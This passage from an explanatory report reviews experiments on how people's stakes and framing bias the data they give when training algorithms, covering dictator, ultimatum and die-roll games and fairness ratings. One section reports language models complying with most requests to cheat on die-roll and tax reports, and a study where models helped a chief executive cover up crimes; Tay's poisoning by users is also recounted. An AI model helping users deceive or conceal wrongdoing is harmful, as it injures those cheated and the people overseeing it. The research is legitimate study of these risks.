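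| Full Pivotality-Others | 30 | 100% | Another pair only | 70.9% | 68.5% |

Full Pivotality is another name for the Baseline version and includes the same 34 dictators. In No Pivotality, the researchers added the choices of 99 earlier dictators to the training data. In Full Pivotality-Others, each dictator trained an algorithm that paid a different pair, and each dictator's own payment came from an algorithm that someone else had trained in the same role.

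Dictators whose data made up only part of the total were about 14 points more selfish where interests conflicted. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility. Someone who supplies 1% of the data can excuse taking the money by reasoning that the algorithm will do much the same whatever they choose.

Dilution also changes the financial incentive, because a dictator with little influence over the algorithm has little to gain from training it. The Full Pivotality-Others version addresses this because its dictators had nothing to gain from the training but were fully responsible for what the algorithm did to another pair. They chose much like the dictators in Full Pivotality. The most informative contrast is between the 68.5% in Full Pivotality-Others and the 80.3% in No Pivotality, since neither group had much to gain from steering the algorithm. Given the standard errors,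 chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

The results are only suggestive. The working paper does not report a correction for multiple tests. With the standard Holm correction for the three comparisons with Full Pivotality, both increases remain significant at the 5% level where interests conflict, but not across all 30 choices. The groups also differed in their share of economics students, which may have affected the results. These students chose selfishly about six percentage points more often than others, and made up 48% of participants in No Pivotality but only 34% in Full Pivotality. Controlling for field of study and other characteristics reduced the difference across all 30 choices from 8.9 points to 6.5.

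Full Pivotality-Others is the version whose trainers come closest to having no stake in the algorithm's behavior. These dictators were slightly more selfish than those in Full Pivotality, but they should have been less selfish if a stake made people train the algorithm more selfishly. The groups are again too small to settle the matter, since the standard errors are compatible with a stake raising selfishness by 10 points or lowering it by 15.

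These dictators also had a stake in their choices. Any of the 30 might determine their pay, so they could not train the algorithm to be generous without risking their own money. An annotator who prefers the honest car advertisement, by contrast, does not lose a sale by clicking on it. To isolate the effect of having a stake in the trained system, researchers would need to pay trainers a flat fee for their 30 choices and vary whether the algorithm's decision affects the trainers.

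### What dilution might do in large datasets

Dilution in a large dataset could make a rater's feedback either less or more self-interested. Someone who contributes one comparison in 100,000 has almost nothing to gain from steering the model, which weakens the motive for strategic misreporting, but also has little reason to feel responsible for what the model does. In the dictator game, the loss of responsibility seems to have mattered more, probably because the selfish option still offered money immediately.

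Whether the same happens in AI training may depend on whether raters benefit immediately from the rating itself. The hurried programmer who accepts flawed code does, and that choice has a negligible effect on the next version of the tool, so the programmer is in much the same position as a dictator in No Pivotality. A paid annotator who compares two advertisements gains nothing immediate from choosing either, so dilution may make the annotator careless rather than selfish. Neither experiment tested someone in the annotator's position.

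Selfishness also did not rise steadily as each dictator's influence shrank. Sharing the training with one other person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. If this pattern is real, raters in a pool of 10,000 need not be more selfish than raters in a pool of 100, and even annotators on a small team might feel little responsibility. The researchers tested no share smaller than one percent, so any conclusion about smaller shares is extrapolation.

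Training can magnify the effect of dilution, as it magnified the sellers' bias in the used-car example. In 15 of the 30 choices, the generous option gave the pair more points in total. In these choices, dictators chose selfishly 48.6% of the time in Full Pivotality and 63.9% of the time in No Pivotality. Suppose a developer treated these 15 choices as a single comparison and trained a language model on them, with equal starting odds and λ at 0.1. The model would choose selfishly about 37% of the time with the Full Pivotality data and more than 99% of the time with the No Pivotality data. Dilution therefore does the most harm when raters are closely divided.

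People's beliefs about other raters may matter too. In every version except Full Pivotality, the researchers paid dictators for correctly guessing what an algorithm trained only on other people's data would choose in three test cases. In Full Pivotality-Others, each additional selfish choice that dictators predicted was associated with about 13 more points of selfishness in their own choices. In No Pivotality, the figure was about five points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that people with almost no influence do not need the excuse that everyone else is selfish. However, the two figures do not clearly differ. Dictators also guessed after making their own choices, so some may have assumed that other people were like them.

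Klockmann and colleagues recommend giving explicit responsibility to the people whose choices train an algorithm, and building ethical rules into the algorithm instead of relying on imitation alone. For annotators, explicit responsibility could mean attaching their names to their labels and sometimes asking them to explain a label. The experiments tested neither remedy, and neither would help much with users, who have not agreed to take any responsibility when they press a thumbs-up button.

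## The ultimatum game experiments: giving up money to train a fair AI

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a split of a sum of money to another, the responder, who can reject it, unlike the receiver in a dictator game. Both players get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects, so turning down $2 out of $10 means giving up $2 to deny the proposer $8. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In practice, proposers tend to offer 40% to 50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026). One prominent explanation is that low offers make people angry enough to pay to punish the proposer.

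Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis used the ultimatum game to compare people who knew that an AI was learning from their choices with people who were told nothing about training. The results are the strongest evidence against the simple view that people train AI systems to pay them more.

### Training an AI they expected to meet

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and analyzed data from 213. Each person played 24 rounds as the responder, with offers ranging from $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from a partner labeled as another participant and half from one labeled as an AI. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid a bonus of 5% of what the participant had earned in it, on top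 of $8.50 an hour for a six-minute task. Turning down a $3 offer therefore cost the participant 15 cents, and only if that round was picked.

The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session, where the bonus would rise to 15%. A webcam icon and a line of text reminded them of this in every round. The other 103, the control group, knew about the follow-up session but not about any training.

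The people training the AI rejected unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3, more often than the other group did (p = 0.01). The groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6. Neither group showed a clear difference in how it responded to offers from an AI and offers from a person.

Rejecting low offers could have been a selfish investment. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up only about 5 cents on average. If the follow-up session also paid for one random round, that person would have earned the money back from an AI that had learned to offer 33 cents more on average, because the bonus in that session was three times as large.

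### Training an AI for strangers

The second experiment separated fairness from investment by adding people who would never face the AI they trained. The researchers divided 339 participants into three groups. One group trained an AI for their own follow-up session, another trained an AI that only other participants would face, and a control group was again told nothing about training. The payments were the same as before.

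The two training groups rejected unfair offers at about the same rate, and both rejected more than the control group. The table converts the published test statistics into standard deviations to show the size of the differences. In the first three rows, people training an AI accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group.

| Comparison | Group sizes | Gap in accepting unfair offers, in standard deviations | p-value |
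|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: training for self and control | 110 and 103 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Experiment 2: training for self and control | 127 and 101 | 0.62 | below 0.001 |
| Experiment 2: training for others and control | 107 and 101 | 0.69 | below 0.001 |
| Experiment 2: training for self and for others | 127 and 107 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Investment cannot explain why people gave up money to train an AI they would never face. Personal benefit may still have made a difference despite the result in the last row, because a gap of up to about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction could go undetected in groups of this size. Even a gap at the top of that range would account for only about half of the effect among people training for themselves.

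### Other explanations for the rejections

Rejecting an unfair offer in these experiments cost participants at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues point to earlier research in which people accepted more unfair offers when more money was at stake. They suggest raising the rewards to find the point at which personal gain outweighs the wish to train a fair AI, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The dictators in the previous section, who mostly chose selfishly, could gain or lose several euros from a single decision by their algorithm.

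The researchers also never told participants how the AI would learn. Rejecting a $2 offer teaches an AI to offer more only if the AI's goal is to have its offers accepted or to learn what people consider fair. An AI that aimed to minimize the participant's earnings might learn to keep making offers the participant would refuse. The results depend on what participants imagined the AI's goal to be, and Treiman and colleagues expect people would behave differently if they knew it. They might, for example, punish low offers more if they thought the AI was trying to maximize its own earnings.

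Reciprocity may also explain why people trained a fair AI for strangers, since they may have assumed that strangers were doing the same for them. To test this, the researchers propose running the experiment without a follow-up session, so that nobody could expect a favor in return. Reciprocity would make the behavior less altruistic, but simple self-interest still would not explain it. One person's rejections could not cause strangers to reject offers too, so a purely selfish participant would have taken the money regardless of what they expected strangers to do.

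Fairness and self-interest are hard to separate in a responder, because both favor higher offers. Training an AI for others removed the personal payoff, but the people who stood to benefit were still responders, like the trainers. They would face an AI proposer, so more generous offers presumably didn't take money from any person. Similarly, a used-car owner who trains an assistant to help other sellers may gain nothing personally but still side with sellers against buyers.

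The rejections give this interpretation some support. A $4 offer leaves the responder with $2 less than the proposer and a $6 offer with $2 more, so someone who wanted equal splits would object to both. In the second experiment, people training an AI rejected $4 offers more often than the control group did, but not higher offers. They seem to have pushed the AI toward treating responders well rather than toward equality. The evidence is limited because $6 was the only offer that favored the responder and the first experiment found no difference at $4. Offers of $8 or $9 would better test whether people will give up money to stop an AI from favoring them.

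### When accepting low offers pays twice

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) later gave people a selfish reason to train an unfair AI. In three experiments, participants again accepted or rejected offers, but the AI was learning to be a responder. In a follow-up session, it would respond to proposals from the participants themselves or from other people.

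Accepting low offers now earned participants money immediately and also taught the AI to accept low offers later. A participant whose AI had learned to accept $2 could offer it $2 and keep $8, while one whose AI rejected anything below $4 could keep only $6. Participants still rejected unfair offers despite these incentives.

This is better evidence against self-interest than the 2023 result, because a fair AI would cost the trainer money in both sessions. But responders also reject low offers in the ordinary game, so the finding shows that the prospect of a later gain did not overcome that tendency. It does not show that people made a special effort to teach fairness.

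The researchers conclude that people relied on intuition more than on deliberation about how to maximize their earnings. This is plausible because *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, as its title indicates, links a more reflective style of thinking to accepting low offers. But a person could also think carefully, see that training a fair AI would cost them money, and choose to do it anyway, so the choice alone does not show whether they acted on intuition or on a considered principle.

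If participants acted on intuition rather than principle, their fairness would be less reassuring for AI training. To see their own interest, they had to work out that accepting a bad offer now would let them make a bad offer to the AI later. A rater who ignores an interest that takes two steps of reasoning to see may still follow an obvious one, such as selling their own car. Raters might also learn to spot their interests with practice, and professional annotators make thousands of comparisons, while these participants played for a few minutes.

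### Rejections that continued after the training ended

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), reports five studies using the original setup, in which the AI learns to make offers. People again changed their behavior to train it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

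The webcam icon might have made people behave better because they felt watched. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that in one study the researchers removed the icon and people still gave up money. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because participants still knew that an AI would learn from what they did. Telling people that they are training an AI may also hint that they ought to teach it something good.

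When participants returned two or three days later, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Surprisingly, those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have fixed their idea of a decent offer.

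Participants kept rejecting unfair offers when there was no longer an AI to train, which suggests that teaching was not their only motive. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool told WashU that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the future. If so, the mention of training still changed behavior, but participants seem less likely to have given up money deliberately to benefit strangers.

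Persistence also makes it harder to measure how training changes a rater's judgments. If a developer asks annotators for their ordinary preferences after a week of labeling, the labeling may have already changed those preferences. It would be safer to ask before they start.

### People who know they are training an AI behave differently

These experiments also show that people behave differently when they know they are training an AI. Their behavior shifted by 0.36 to 0.69 standard deviations, which is larger than the quarter of a standard deviation that the lawsuit experiments suggested for the effect of having a stake, though the two figures measure different kinds of judgment. A developer who treats training choices as a record of ordinary behavior could therefore be wrong even if no rater has anything to gain.

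Later work by Treiman's group suggests a narrower conclusion than her statement, reported in Communications of the ACM, that merely introducing the idea of AI was enough to change behavior. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants decide whether their choices would train an AI for future participants, and whether to read about how the AI would use those choices. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who did not know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

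People chose whether to read the disclosure, so those who did may already have cared more about fairness. A second experiment varied the amount of information, but long and short disclosures produced similar reading times and similar changes in behavior. It is still unclear whether reading itself made people stricter.

*Opting In?* is the closest thing to a replication of the earlier results, but it is by the same three researchers and uses the same game. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. The nearest parallel from other researchers is about assessment rather than training. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI is evaluating them, because they believe AI values analytical qualities.

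If the pattern holds for AI products, paid annotators and ordinary users will give different kinds of feedback. Annotators know that their job is to train a model, so they may choose the behavior they think an AI should have. Most users have clicked past a consent notice without reading it, and their feedback is probably closer to what they want at that moment. Pooling the two kinds of feedback mixes different standards. Even among users, the few who read the notice may respond differently from the rest.

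Neither kind of data is always better. In GovTech, Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from people who drive with unusual care because they know it is learning. In a city where drivers often run yellow lights, a car that never runs them might be more dangerous. Some people also change their behavior for reasons other than fairness. Treiman and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

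Knowing that their feedback trains an AI could also counter raters' self-interest. The hurried programmer from the first section might reject flawed code if a message explained that the assistant would learn from the choice and pass the flaw on to others. But the programmer would have to read the message, and rejecting the code would mean doing ten minutes of work rather than losing a few cents.

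## The die-roll experiments: choosing training data for a machine that can cheat

In the dictator and ultimatum games, people trained an algorithm through choices that also paid them directly. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) separated training from direct payment for some participants in two of its 13 experiments. These participants picked a set of training data, which earned them nothing in itself, and then received whatever the trained machine earned. Dishonest data led to higher earnings, and about half of these participants picked it.

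### Ten rolls and four ways to report them

In the die-roll task, a participant sees the result of a roll, reports a number, and earns one cent for each point reported. Someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 6 gains four cents by lying. In the original version, people roll in private, so researchers can detect lying only across a group, when reports average well above the expected 3.5. Köbis and colleagues showed the rolls on a screen instead, which let them check every report but also tends to make people more honest.

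Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. One who always reported a 6 earned 60 cents, which the researchers called full cheating. They called anything in between partial cheating. The sums are tiny, but earlier studies found that behavior in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a machine to do it, in one of three ways:

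- **Rules:** they entered the number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Training data:** they chose one of three datasets, which were honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest.
- **Goal:** they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to these four groups. The second, with 801 people, let those in the three machine groups report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. The table includes only those who chose to delegate, and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

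| Method | Forced: people | Forced: honest | Voluntary: people | Voluntary: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | 152 | 95% (90–98) | 205 | 95% (93–99) |
| Rules | 142 | about 75% (67–81) | 104 | about 75% (67–84) |
| Training data | 150 | about 50% (43–60) | 103 | about 50% (37–58) |
| Goal | 153 | about 15% (8–19) | 99 | about 15% (10–25) |

People who chose to delegate cheated about as often as people who had no choice, so it does not seem that they were less honest to begin with. About half delegated in each group, although the researchers had expected more to do so when the instructions could be vague. People took advantage of a vague interface when they had one, but they do not seem to have sought it out.

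### Picking the behavior a machine will learn

According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the three datasets came from earlier players. Every report matched the roll in the honest dataset, every report was a 6 in the fully dishonest one, and the third mixed accurate reports with inflated ones.

Each dataset showed ten rolls but only five reports. Köbis and colleagues left out the other five to create some uncertainty and to imitate programmers who look at only part of their data. But the uncertainty was limited. When a separate group predicted what a machine would do after training on each dataset, their most common answers were correct.

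The machine was a simple program rather than a language model. It calculated how far the earlier players' reports exceeded their rolls and adjusted the new rolls in a similar way, partly at random. The fully dishonest dataset pushed reports toward 6 but didn't guarantee a 6, so a participant who chose it was trying to earn the maximum but might earn slightly less.

This experiment comes closer to a rater with a stake than the dictator game did, because all of the money came through the trained machine. Each participant was also the machine's only trainer and could not spread the responsibility among many people. But the experiment had no disinterested trainers. The comparison group reported its own rolls and had the same money at stake, so the results show that people cheat more through a machine than in person, but not how many would pick the dishonest data if they were paid a flat fee.

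That missing group matters partly because careless participants who clicked at random would pick a dishonest dataset two times in three. But random clicking cannot explain much of the result. If everyone else had been as honest as the self-reporters, about 73% of participants would have had to choose at random to bring honesty down to 50%.

In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This resembles choosing between finished AI products by their behavior, and participants again favored the behavior that paid them.

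### Vague instructions as moral cover

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out a lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit has only named a goal and can leave the machine to find the dishonest way of reaching it. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares using the dial to asking someone to minimize a tax bill and then looking away, instead of telling them exactly how to lie on the form.

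The order of the results fits this account, but vagueness cannot explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not predicted. Handing over the task may loosen people's standards even when the instructions are exact, or people may find it easier to set a dishonest policy once than to type a false number after each roll.

The results with natural language are a bigger problem for the account. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a chatbot and for another person, and could be as vague as they liked. One participant wrote that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. When participants reported what they had wanted, only about 25% of the instructions counted as requests for any cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. Independent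 readers put the figure at 40%, still well below the rate with the dial. The chance to be vague was apparently not enough to produce as much cheating as the dial did. Having to write a request may make people think about what they are asking for, while a dial or a menu of datasets presents cheating as a normal option.

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025), Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested the account more directly. They pointed out that the three interfaces differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause, so they gave all 788 participants the same seven-point dial. Half could preview exactly what the machine would report at each setting. Separately, half saw the ends of the dial labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of labels referring to accuracy and profit.

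The preview made no detectable difference to how much people cheated. The average setting was 4.28 with it and 4.09 without it, on a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (full cheating). People who had the preview did use it, trying more settings and predicting their earnings more accurately than people without it.

The labels mattered much more. With moral labels instead of neutral ones, the share choosing full cheating fell from 31% to 20%, and the share choosing full honesty rose from 11% to 30%. The average unearned bonus fell from about 16 pence to about 11.

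These results count against the idea that people cheat because they don't know what the machine will do. They support a narrower version of the researchers' account, in which people cheat more readily when they don't have to call it cheating. Even this version leaves much unexplained, because 70% of people with the moral labels still did not choose full honesty. The participants and procedures differed from those of Köbis and colleagues, but 70% is far higher than the 5% who cheated when reporting for themselves.

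Other kinds of uncertainty may still help people excuse themselves. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) found that people cheated more on average when they did not know the rules of the machine that checked their reports of die rolls. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked people to choose between two charitable donations or delegate the decision. People delegated more often to an AI than to another person, and rated AI's moral abilities higher when they could delegate to it. They had no money of their own at stake, so they may have been trying to escape a difficult decision rather than to profit.

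### Other reasons to choose the dishonest option

When Engelmann and colleagues asked participants how they had chosen a setting, the answers were about honesty, money or a compromise between the two. Some participants may still have been playing with the dial, since only 25 cents was at stake. But someone out for mischief would have little reason to avoid a setting because it was labeled "cheating".

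Low perceived harm is more plausible, because cheating took money only from the researchers' budget. It cannot by itself explain the differences between interfaces, since a false report cost the researchers the same amount however a participant requested it. But it could still have made people more willing to use whatever cover for cheating an interface gave them.

Köbis and colleagues also ran a version in which cheating hurt a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, and a 35% tax on it went to the Red Cross, which most of them strongly supported. Of the 1,390 instructions that people wrote for human and machine agents, 307 (22%) asked for some cheating. That is close to the 25% in the die-roll task, so harm to a charity did not obviously restrain people. But the tasks differed in other ways, and the tax version did not include the choice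 of training data or the dial, where the effect of harm would be most informative here.

Participants may also have thought that cheating was allowed. The researchers had supplied the dishonest datasets and the profit setting, and Engelmann and colleagues ask what could seem wrong with maximizing profit in a paid online experiment. Their participants rated high settings as more permissible under the neutral labels, and reported little guilt under any of the labels. This explanation is hard to separate from moral cover, because a person who wants to cheat has good reason to treat being offered a dishonest option as permission to choose it.

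The drop from 50% honesty with datasets to 15% with the dial may partly reflect the dial's larger number of dishonest options, which let people cheat slightly. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have produced 14% honesty, almost exactly the rate that Köbis and colleagues observed. But the settings people chose in the later experiment clustered at the top and in the middle, which suggests that most people chose deliberately.

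Perhaps people shift responsibility onto the machine. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports a dictator game in which about 35% of people involved ChatGPT in carrying out their decision, even though it took longer. Those people gave less to the other player, but this may be because people who already wanted to keep the money chose to involve ChatGPT. In the die-roll task, participants did not ask a chatbot to cheat significantly more than they asked a person to. In the tax version, they asked the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%, a small but real difference.

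### Whether the agent refuses

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to other people and to language models. The human agents could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, yet many refused to cheat. In the die-roll task, people fully complied with 42% of requests for full cheating, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax version, the figures were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4.

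The researchers tried to stop the models from cheating with three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. Without any message, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

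Putting the prohibition at the end of the user's request worked best, cutting the odds of compliance by more than 99%. That corresponds very roughly to a drop in compliance from an average of 93% to 10%. In the tax version, it cut the odds by 94%. GPT-4 became mostly honest under every message, but the other three models still mostly complied in the die-roll task under the other five combinations of message and placement. The most effective method is impractical, since a user who wants to cheat will not add a sentence forbidding it.

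These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones often behave differently. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that leading models passed at least 93% of tests of whether they resist unsafe pressure and report misconduct. But in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), many models followed a chief executive's instructions to cover up crimes for profit, so refusal still depends on the model and the situation.

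Refusal is less of a safeguard when people shape a system through training. The program trained on the dishonest dataset had no mechanism for refusing it, and a reward model likewise fits whatever ratings it receives.

### From choosing a dataset to rating one output at a time

A used-car seller who picks the advertisement that omits the gearbox fault is in a similar position to someone choosing a dataset. Both choose among the behaviors offered, without having to write an instruction to deceive anyone. Both may see only a small sample of what the machine will learn from.

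An overall pattern is easier to see in a dataset than in a single output. Five reports of 6 in a row reveal a policy of cheating, while one advertisement that omits a fault could look like an oversight. But a rater who compares outputs one at a time sees each specific omission, which makes the task closer to writing a rule that turns a 1 into a 6. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters more.

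Participants who chose the dishonest dataset were openly pursuing money. This was not self-serving bias, because a report either matched the roll or did not, and they could hardly believe that the dataset was accurate. It was not strategic misreporting either, because nobody had asked them which dataset was best. An annotator comparing two answers can more easily favor the profitable one sincerely, but has less to gain from any single choice.

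If the interface affects raters this much, training could greatly amplify the difference. Suppose 25% of ratings favored hiding the fault under one rating format, as with explicit rules, and 50% under another, as with datasets. If the model started out equally likely to hide or disclose the fault and λ were 0.1, training on the first format's ratings would make it hide the fault in about one in 59,000 advertisements, while training on the second's would make it hide the fault in half of them.

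Developers could try naming the problem on the rating screen, for example by asking which advertisement conceals a known fault before asking which is better. The experiment with relabeled dials suggests this would help more than explaining how the ratings train the model. Some raters would probably still choose the advertisement that pays them, just as a fifth of participants still chose the setting labeled "maximize cheating".

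## Rating algorithms that decide about the rater

A job applicant who has just been accepted or rejected by a screening program may not be the best judge of whether the program is fair. Psychologists distinguish the fairness of a decision from its outcome favorability, which is whether it favored the person judging it. In the die-roll experiments, people knowingly picked a dishonest machine. The studies in this section asked people to judge whether an algorithm's behavior is fair or right, which is closer to what developers want from raters.

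### A sham test for better-paid work

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some workers hold a "Masters" qualification, which gives them access to exclusive and usually better-paid tasks. The researchers told 590 American workers that the site was trying out a new algorithm for awarding the qualification, and analyzed the answers of 579.

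Each worker read a description of how the organization had built the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates. For half the workers, the rates were nearly equal across groups, at about 6.4%. The other half saw error rates of about 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and about 0.7% for white workers and 6.4% for Asian workers. After a quiz on this material, workers predicted their own result, submitted their worker ID and learned whether they had passed. The researchers actually assigned passes and fails at random, and revealed this at the end.

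Before that, workers rated the algorithm's fairness on six statements, from 1 to 7. Workers who failed rated it 1.03 points lower (about 0.7 standard deviations) than those who passed. Workers who saw unequal error rates rated it 0.40 points lower (about 0.26 standard deviations) than those who saw equal ones. The worker's own result therefore had about 2.6 times the effect of the evidence of discrimination.

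The table shows the ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts for a worker who expected to pass, as about three quarters did.

| Worker's own result | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failed | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Workers who passed under a discriminatory algorithm thought it fairer than workers who failed under an even-handed one.

The ratio of 2.6 depends on the size of the prize and how bad the table looked, and Wang and colleagues tried only one pair of tables. They also acknowledge that "error" was ambiguous. A high error rate for women could mean that the algorithm wrongly failed or wrongly passed them, so some workers may not have known whom it hurt.

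Some of the outcome effect may be reasonable inference. A worker who is confident in their own record and fails has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes, and one of the six statements was about mistakes. By the same reasoning, workers who expected to fail should have thought better of an algorithm that failed them, but they thought worse of it (p = 0.02), so inference is unlikely to explain the whole effect. It may still explain some of these workers' ratings, because not all of them doubted their own work. For example, one woman over 54 wrote that the system put her at two disadvantages, so a pass would have given her a reason to change her mind about it.

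Deliberate protest is harder to rule out. The workers believed the site was still experimenting, so those who failed might have rated the algorithm poorly in the hope that the site would drop it. That would be strategic misreporting rather than self-serving bias.

The experiment also had no group that rated the algorithm without learning a result, so it shows how far apart winners' and losers' ratings are, but not how far either group's ratings are from those of a disinterested rater.

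Descriptions of who built the algorithm and how it worked explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The algorithm's result affected women's ratings more than men's, and hardly affected the ratings of people with a degree above a bachelor's. Only 70 participants had such a degree, so this offers weak reassurance to developers who hire highly educated raters. The researchers also tested 22 interactions with personal characteristics at once, and about one in 20 such tests would look significant by chance.

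### Feedback that rewards leniency

If passing raises a person's rating by about one point, an algorithm can improve its average rating just by passing more people. On Wang and colleagues' figures, the discriminatory algorithm would match the even-handed one's average rating if it passed 38 percentage points more of its applicants. This assumes that the effects stay the same at other pass rates and that raters see the error rates. Applicants rarely see them, and without them even a small difference in pass rates could decide which algorithm looks fairer.

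Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who uses user feedback to judge an algorithm's fairness has to account for outcome favorability, meaning whether the result favored the rater. A developer could record each rater's result and compare two algorithms only among people who got the same result. It would be simpler to ask for the rating before people learn their result, much as assigning roles late helped the bargainers in the lawsuit experiments.

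Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger study, *AI Resource Allocation*. They asked 929 adults in Germany to imagine an AI allocating work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and waited for what looked like 40 other people to do the same. Each participant got their preferred option in two of the four scenarios.

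Getting that option raised ratings of the outcome's fairness by 1.44 points on a five-point scale. It raised ratings of the procedure's fairness by 0.83 points, although the procedure was the same. Asking about the procedure instead of the outcome reduced the effect by about two fifths. Explaining how the AI had decided, whether briefly or in detail, made no difference.

The bias is probably smaller than 1.44 points. When an allocation is supposed to reflect people's preferences, giving them what they asked for is part of what makes it fair. Participants also experienced both kinds of result, which may have widened the gap between their ratings.

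The effect does not seem to depend on an AI making the decision. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) told 329 participants that either a lecturer or an AI had assigned their university course topics. Participants' perceptions depended on whether the assignment was favorable rather than on who had made it. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 209 litigants, who thought court officials were fairer after a favorable decision.

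### Approving of a car and buying one

People can also hold a general view about how machines should treat everyone but make an exception for their own. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, documented this in six online surveys of US residents. The surveys described a self-driving car that must either stay on course and kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

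In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives at stake.

Respondents were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, people who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But when respondents rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 19 for a car that minimized casualties and 50 for one that protected its passengers.

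The fourth survey is the most useful for AI training because the same 267 people judged the same algorithms in three different ways. They divided 100 points among several algorithms according to how moral each one was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three. People were therefore willing to buy a car that sacrificed one person to save ten, as long as they were not the person sacrificed.

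Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if others follow a rule but each person is tempted not to. Respondents may approve of self-sacrificing cars partly out of self-interest, because other people's cars would then protect them as pedestrians. They also give up nothing by calling such a car moral.

Later studies also find that people's moral approval of a car differs from their willingness to buy it, though the gap is not always the same size. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) asked 239 Italians to rate different cars from 0 to 100. For moral acceptability, the car that minimized casualties averaged 77 and the car that put its passenger first averaged 38. For willingness to buy, the averages were 58 and 52. The car that minimized casualties therefore led by 39 points on acceptability but only six on willingness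 to buy, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents had preferred to buy the car that protected its passenger. The Italians had just completed an exercise in impartial thinking, described below, which may have made them more willing to buy the car that minimized casualties.

Taking a side does not always change which choice most people prefer. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) describes an earlier study in which people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. Most of those who took the passenger's perspective still chose to sacrifice the passenger.

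### Hiding who is the passenger

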